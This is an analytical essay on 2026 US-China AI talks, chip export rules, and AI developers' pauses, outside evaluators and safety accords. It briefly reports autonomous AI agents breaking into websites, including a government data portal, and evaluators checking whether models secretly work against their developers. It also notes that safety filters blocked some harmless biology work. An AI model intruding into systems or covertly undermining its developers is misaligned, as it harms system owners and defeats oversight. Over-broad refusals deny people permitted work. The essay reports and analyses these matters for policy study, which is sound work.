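Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of the AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House gave no date for the AI channel to open. The Greek technology site InfoCom observed that the two sides also did not explain which incidents would justify using it or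 what each would have to tell the other.

The channel is an agreed confidence-building measure, because both sides made the same promise at the same time. Xi's public remarks were closer to a unilateral gesture. He said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as opposition to new limits.

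Because China is behind, it had reason to urge caution whether or not it meant to be cautious itself, so Xi's remark was weak evidence of its intentions. Trump was suspicious, telling reporters after the summit, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and adding that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Trump put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, while Amodei put it at six to twelve months. Either estimate gave Trump a reason to talk and a reason not to slow down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that confidence in the lead gave Trump more room to approve the discussions. That confidence also made him reluctant to share anything in them. Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

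The summit may still have changed what each government believed about the other's fears. Chinese and American officials now both said in public that AI could cause accidents neither side wanted. But Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

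### What came of the November talks

In a November 10 speech on his aims for the next round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

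Some Chinese participants seem to have wanted firmer rules. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that September had left little time and that November would deal with specifics. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. Such a penalty would make the channel more than a means of communication. But this was commentary on what the talks might achieve, and Beijing did not necessarily ask for all of it.

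The two sides had confirmed the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site udn. It is unclear whether they met that day or what any meeting produced.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would cover much more than the 2024 promise, which applied only to nuclear weapons.

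But only the American side has described the agreement in these terms. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account included no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump and Xi also issued a four-point declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day, but none of the points concerned AI, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026).

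The agreement's main terms are also undefined. Suppose a commander sends 200 drones to destroy every missile launcher they find in a valley. The commander approved the operation, but software chose each target, so one government could call this compliance and the other a violation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A rival watching the drones could not tell whether a person had confirmed each strike.

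Earlier policies leave room for such disagreements. American rules already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not require a person to approve every shot. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Both governments could therefore accept Bessent's wording without changing any programme.

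On November 20 Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super", he said of the technology. This was a clear change of tone from September, when he had said he would rather not put up limits, but it was a promise to agree on something later. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

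### What the governments did in the same months

On September 30, five days after Xi's visit ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Officials had presumably planned the command well before the summit, so it was probably not a response to anything Xi said, but the talks did not lead the Pentagon to delay the announcement.

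There is less evidence about China's armed forces because Beijing announces less. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. He feared that without defined limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A military that competes on speed has a strong reason to keep human approval brief, even if it sincerely intends to continue requiring it.

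Chip export rules give the clearest comparison between what governments say and what they do, because governments have to publish them. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. It took effect on the day the leaders met. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

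The two governments had more success with ceremonial gestures. Trump greeted Xi at an air base outside Washington in September, and Xi reciprocated in November by meeting Trump at Shenzhen airport. It was the first time Xi had personally welcomed a foreign leader at an airport since he took power in 2012. Neither government could lose anything in AI by reciprocating this kind of gesture.

Trump had put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked him about his divided advisers before the trip, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". If he delayed the limits to please Xi, the delay was real restraint and perhaps the closest either government came to a unilateral AI gesture that autumn. But American chip companies also wanted to keep selling to China, and Trump argued that if the United States refused to sell chips, China would make its own.

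Chinese buyers placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that American licences allowed them to buy. Bessent said China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If he is right, the few orders were not a sign of restraint, even though fewer chips mean less computing power, because a country that builds its own supply is harder to slow down later.

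Beijing also continued with its broader plans, including its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of key areas of the economy by 2027. In their 2026 announcements, the two governments did not ask China to change that target or the United States to build fewer data centres. Trump was urging American communities to accept more of them and said he would not let American companies build them abroad.

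The agreements did not cover model releases either. Companies mostly make those decisions, and Anthropic was considering a new model the month Xi came to Washington.

The summits have done little to encourage reciprocation or slow competition, though the governments that held them did not promise more. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead, partly because he considered Chinese models dangerous. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan read the American position similarly. He thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage.

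Relations might have been worse without the summits. Beijing might have carried out its threatened countermeasures at once, or Trump might have approved the chip limits he postponed. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the new chip rule does not prove that the meetings achieved nothing.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, France, Canada and four other countries joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and will alert each other to serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

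The Paris Call could do little about the contest between the two leading governments because neither signed it. The American pledge on anti-satellite missiles similarly attracted many friendly countries but not the rivals it was meant to influence. Unlike that pledge, the Paris Call also drew several American companies, which signed without their government. A French or Canadian official might therefore hear about an accident at OpenAI through the Paris Call, while a Chinese official would have to hear about it through Washington.

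A government's decision to sign or refuse an AI declaration does not prove whether it is careful or reckless. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier. In February 2025 China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, and the United States refused. Neither declaration required China to give up anything in the race, so its signatures are weak evidence of how it would treat a declaration that did.

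### Politics at home

Trump's statements changed a good deal between September and November. In September he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow its development. At APEC he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he called almost completely good apart from some "bad elements". A day later he announced the joint guardrails, then repeated that whoever wins with AI wins. He told Fox News he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

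Some of this may reflect domestic events. Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a series of technology outages. In the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost seats, voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, warned that humans might not keep control of far more capable systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

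Both these pressures and Xi's arguments could push a president towards restraint, and the public record is not enough to separate their effects. The practical problem for Beijing is that what Trump says one month is a poor guide to what he will say the next.

Domestic pressure on chips runs the other way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favoured selling chips to China. Bessent was more hawkish and complained about delays in restricting exports. In early December members of Congress were seeking Trump's approval for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

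Trump's win-set on chips was shrinking, meaning there were fewer deals he could get accepted at home (the term is Putnam's). Beijing has criticised the export controls for years, so easing them is probably the gesture it would value most. But easing them had become one of the hardest gestures for an American president to make. If Congress writes the controls into law, a later president could not easily trade them away.

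Before the May talks became regular, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that keeping chips out of the AI dialogue might improve its atmosphere. That seems right, and it would also protect talks about accidents from the next export dispute. But negotiators who cannot discuss chips have little to offer in exchange for restraint. In the trade talks, by contrast, the two sides could propose to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and each could count what the other gave up.

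American law could make promises about military AI more believable. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed. Chinese officials could read such a law, and an American administration that ignored it would risk trouble in Congress and the courts. Bessent's account of a private conversation does not bind anyone in this way.

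There is little comparable evidence about Chinese politics. Xi does not face a competitive election, and officials who disagree with his AI policy seldom say so in public. On November 7 Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, asked at a meeting in Shenzhen why AI could not be mainly a field for cooperation, according to 吳 in *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*. He wanted both countries to stop stretching the idea of national security and to work together on risks. But he no longer holds office, and his remarks are too close to the official line to be evidence of a split.

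Chinese observers watch American politics for signs that an agreement will last. After the midterms, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the Republican losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it warmly, but Beijing can also see from it how much depends on two people, one of whom must leave office in January 2029.

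### Talking without slowing down

The best argument for the incident channel is that it could help keep an unintended intrusion by AI agents from being mistaken for an attack, whether or not it slows AI. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if similar agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would persuade the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

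A phone call alone would not convince a rival that an AI agent's intrusion was accidental, because an attacker would also claim that it was. Suppose officials in Beijing think there is a 40% chance that an intrusion was an accident. If Washington would call to deny an attack 95% of the time whether the intrusion was accidental or deliberate, the call leaves their estimate at 40%. Suppose instead that Washington also hands over the agent's activity records and shuts it down within the hour, and that it would do this after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. The estimate then rises to 73%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the two governments need to agree in advance what information a caller must provide.

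An AI hotline also works only if both governments answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had also suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Beijing has tended to cut contact when relations are bad, which is when Washington has most wanted it. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted, asked who would sit at each end of the hotline and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. The hotline's usefulness depends more on those details than on the leaders' friendship.

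The nuclear hotline of 1963 suggests what to expect if governments get the details right. Moscow and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to reassure each other about naval movements in the Mediterranean, and that alone made it worth having. But it did not visibly slow the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

Some critics worry that governments use talks like these as a substitute for restraint. Leaders can announce a dialogue, tell a frightened public that they are dealing with the problem, and then go on as before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a limited precedent, because public protest faded after testing moved underground. An AI channel could similarly reduce public opposition if it prevented the accidents most likely to turn voters against the race.

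There is little evidence that dialogue replaced restraint in 2026. It could have done so only if restraint was otherwise likely, and Trump refused to slow down before, during and after the September summit. Xi had made no public offer to pause Chinese development either. The channel gave both leaders something to announce, but there is no sign that it replaced a better agreement they would otherwise have reached. The danger may be greater later, if public alarm grows and a government needs a visible way to show its concern.

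The talks could affect the pace of development if they covered what developers must do before releasing a model. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on November 24 that this was the next subject worth discussing. If both countries required the same safety tests, every developer would lose some time, but none would fall behind a rival that skipped them. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods is a small step in that direction, but neither government could easily tell whether the other's companies had run the tests.

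## Do AI developers slow down when a rival says it has?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to hold back any model whose safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. Other leading developers followed with policies of their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, so they reciprocated at least on paper.

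But a company can change its own voluntary policy. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it had a level 3 model, but in May 2025 it released its first level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, before it had fully defined level 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" because a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

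Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, removed a more important promise, that Anthropic would slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about a model's risks. Anthropic will now delay only until it has used up its lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

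Anthropic had offered to hold back even if nobody else did (CD, in Jervis's terms), but then limited how long it would do so, which made the promise safer for Anthropic and less reassuring to anyone else. By June the company was arguing that a pause by one developer would mostly change which developer was ahead. The day before Anthropic made that argument, OpenAI had published a report saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but both companies acted unilaterally within six months.

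### Five steps in 2026

| Date | Step | Cost | What outsiders could see | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week halt to some training, with its largest run still on hold | Delayed research, extra monitoring | OpenAI's own account | No rival announced a pause |
| September 12 | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Staff time, some risk to trade secrets | The evaluators' reports | OpenAI promised the same that day and signed narrower agreements in November |
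| Late September | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost research time and a lost release | A model that didn't appear | No rival announced a matching pause |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Little at first | Signatures, and perhaps audits later | The six signed together |
| November 30 | Anthropic discloses a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait before new models help build successors | Lost research time | Anthropic's own account | OpenAI proposed shared limits but no new pause |

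Safety and security incidents prompted OpenAI's two pauses, but Amodei says no such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Any developer that might have responded to these steps also had its own reasons to slow down or speed up, so the order of events alone is not enough to show whether it was responding to a rival.

### Nobody matched a pause

Osgood wanted each step announced in advance, but OpenAI disclosed its first pause, a two-week halt, only after it had happened, so no competitor could have matched it week for week. The company would not say when its wider slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised a Guardian report. Anthropic likewise disclosed on November 30 that it had put off a run planned for that month.

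OpenAI's August slowdown did delay some of its work and require more computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described tighter isolation of research systems and new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. Many tasks involving the company's next model, Astra, stayed on hold until engineers could move them to safer systems.

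From outside, though, OpenAI hardly seemed to have slowed. It launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after disclosing the halt. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman suggested at the launch that people might one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence to about this model. A competitor that judged OpenAI by its products would have seen a reason to hurry. The launch doesn't prove that the halt was a sham, because a launch comes at the end of months of work.

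OpenAI's research data are consistent with this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, the month of the announcement. OpenAI linked the rise to wider use of its coding agents and to more available computing power. Some of that power may have been free because larger jobs were on hold, though this is a guess. Either way, the company had stopped some of its training and was doing more of other research.

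The September pause was broader. In the week before September 28, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It then dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who heads its safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar". The dropped release let outsiders see an effect of OpenAI's restraint, which they usually can't.

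Anthropic published the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, that same month. It must have been preparing the model for a long time, so the timing is poor evidence that it was exploiting OpenAI's pause, but it does suggest that the pause didn't persuade Anthropic to wait. Google, Meta and xAI announced no halt either. In August, PYMNTS had already contrasted OpenAI with Meta under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

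OpenAI answered Amodei on November 30 with its proposal for limits on superintelligence. It also wanted developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each new threshold. It offered no new delay but cited its September pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards.

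OpenAI may have thought that it had already taken its turn by pausing twice while Anthropic kept going, and that Anthropic was now catching up. Anthropic saw itself as going beyond what any incident required and inviting others to follow. When two rivals each believe they moved first, each will wait for the other, even if both are acting in good faith.

### Access was easier to promise

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. He also called on governments to require other developers to admit them. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key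 to verifying any promise about pace.

Sam Altman answered the same day, writing "We will do the same" in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). This is the clearest case of reciprocation in the sequence. Altman named the proposal, credited Amodei and promised a matching step, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right", which was praise but did not promise a matching step.

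Anthropic had begun acting on its promise a month before the essay. From August 12, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working inside the company to study how much AI was speeding up AI research. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models.

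METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic planned three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, started at the lowest level, which requires permission to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and both had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could say.

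OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's post. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each one's role. Apollo looks for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, and Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR searches for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

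These arrangements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standard for such work exists yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

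A bigger gap for verifying a pause is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned that a paused run had restarted, Apollo might be unable to report it.

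Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised far more, and getting no good answer. Former employees in a dispute with the company aren't neutral witnesses, but the published terms support their main complaint.

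OpenAI therefore did reciprocate, but with less than Anthropic had offered, much as Goldstein's model of great powers would predict. Its response may owe less to Anthropic than Altman's post suggests. Altman made his promise on September 12 in response to Amodei, but by November OpenAI had other reasons to keep part of it. When the company announced the evaluators, it tied them to its commitments under the White House Accord, and California sued it over safety the same week.

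### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk, Amodei and Brockman. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

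The Accord is an agreed confidence-building measure, since the companies committed themselves together. By signing it, Google, Meta and xAI promised outside review less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, though none of them had made such a promise in response to the essay. A company gave up little by signing when all its main American competitors did too. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing.

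Trump called the document "morally binding". It sets no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted. It also contains no request to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

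The promises have since become somewhat firmer. On December 3 the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. An auditor who checks a company's controls could learn a good deal about its training runs. No one has announced the publication rules that will determine whether competitors learn any of this.

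### Disclosure spread too

AI companies also published more about themselves that autumn. In September OpenAI released data on how far AI was automating the company's research, and called for a rule requiring every AI company to disclose such progress. Its figures showed agents doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google released data on how its staff use AI, and that Anthropic had not published anything as detailed. Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting safety incidents.

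On November 22 OpenAI went further and published its record of pretraining loss, also called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower figure means a stronger base model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he hoped other developers would adopt the measure as a basis for common limits, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

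This gesture was more useful than a pause in one respect, because it gave outsiders something to examine. Perplexity is a limited measure, since it misses everything a model learns after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies that prepare text differently. OpenAI also chose what to measure and used a small set of its own data. Still, a competitor with its own models and data can judge whether the published curve is plausible, which it can't do with a statement that a run is on hold.

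Developers find it hardest to disclose the facts that rivals most want. METR published its study of Anthropic in November, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance. In its own summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

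That is a serious limit for the public, though perhaps a smaller one for OpenAI. METR works inside both companies, so each can consider how careful and independent METR has been in its own experience before deciding whether to believe METR's findings about the other. A shared inspector is one way to reassure a rival without handing over trade secrets, but it would have to cover the same things at both companies, and METR does not yet do that.

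### Did anything slow down?

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one.

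OpenAI's curve also shows acceleration. Pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It then dropped steeply by GPT-6.2, and further in a model OpenAI had not released. METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. So OpenAI's base models improved rapidly in the same year the company paused twice.

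At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Ramez Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out, so the pauses probably don't explain it. If he is right, a company loses less by pausing than its leaders fear, since a few weeks are less likely to decide which company wins.

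None of these measures could detect a pause as short as the ones in 2026. A company that would have doubled its pace of progress but lost six weeks, about 12% of the year, would still average about 1.8 times its old pace, well inside METR's range of uncertainty. So a rival can't use published progress to check whether a delay happened, and nobody can rule out that the pauses slightly slowed a very fast year.

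Anthropic's 14-day wait is also small next to the acceleration it is meant to control. Suppose building a new generation of models once took 180 days and now takes 90 because the previous generation helps. If the company did nothing for 14 days before using each new model, the cycle would take 104 days. A 90-day wait, the upper end of what Amodei recommended, would bring it back to 180 days. In practice, researchers would carry on with older models during the wait, so either wait would slow development by less than this.

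Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* interprets the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. The gap may also reflect how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

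### The race to the top

Amodei thinks one company's good behaviour can spread without any agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

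The record of 2026 fits this account for some kinds of restraint. Safety frameworks spread in 2023 and 2024, and the use of outside evaluators spread in 2026. Staff mattered. More than 1,100 AI workers signed a statement asking the US government to help pace development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reported that safety researchers at both companies had resigned by September, accusing the industry of rushing towards superintelligence without adequate controls. A company that competes for such people has good reason to let in outside evaluators.

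The market supports delay much less. Customers want the best model available, and few will wait while a developer is being careful. Amodei gave two examples in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic at the advocacy group Encode. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons research also block some harmless work, and competitors have won business by advertising looser filters.

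In the second example, rivals took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. They could see what it was doing because any biologist whose question the model refused could tell them. As with the nuclear test halts, visible restraint wasn't enough to make the other side follow when it still wanted what it would have to give up.

In his commentary on Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz made the deeper objection that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages others to do both. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that must stay in front to set an example can never slow down by more than its lead, which is roughly what version 3 of Anthropic's policy now provides.

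Calvin listed other evidence of Anthropic's intentions, including computing deals worth $500 billion, a team designing its own chips, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. That is a fair defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but a competitor deciding whether to wait will look at what Anthropic is able to do next year, and the computing deals are better evidence of that than six weeks without a training run.

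Chinese developers have even less reason to respond. No Chinese company signed the Accord, and none publicly answered the American pauses with one of its own. Amodei's September plan asked democratic governments to seek coordination with China while keeping their controls on chip exports, and Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. There are serious arguments for these policies, but Osgood would still have expected the threat to outweigh the invitation to coordinate. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that American restraint was never meant as a signal to it.

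### A delay in the month of a share listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November, the month it had planned to begin the run. A competitor could suspect that the company had commercial reasons to wait, such as keeping its chips for paying customers while investors watched its first results. No public evidence shows this, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can't see how the company uses its chips.

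Amodei said that during the delay Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. He said the company had also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Competitors can observe the pause in releases, but they have to rely on Amodei's account for the rest. METR's staff, however, are well placed to notice if the big run starts early. If METR confirmed the delay, it would be the first AI pause confirmed by an outsider.

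The listing is also a reason to take the delay more seriously, because a private company can lose six weeks quietly, whereas a newly listed one has shareholders who may sell. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the announcement, which made it an awkward time to disclose a delay. On the day of the announcement they were up about 10%, at $101.10. One day's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company, and a delay that investors don't mind is weaker evidence of good faith.

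On the day Amodei's first essay appeared, Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, saying the company had too much to do, including work on safety. That decision may have made OpenAI's later pause easier. The reason he gave could also have been a convenient explanation for a company that wasn't ready to list. Both companies could have had commercial motives for steps that looked responsible, and no outsider could test whether they did.

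### Why the companies can't simply agree

Under American antitrust law, a developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but competitors that agree to delay theirs may be illegally restraining trade, because customers would get fewer or later products than under competition. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination on the pace of development would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

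Good intentions aren't a reliable defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, holding that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful. In a case closer to a technology race, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled in 1969. Delaying pollution controls harms the public, whereas a pause in AI might protect it, but a company's lawyers would have to persuade a court of that difference.

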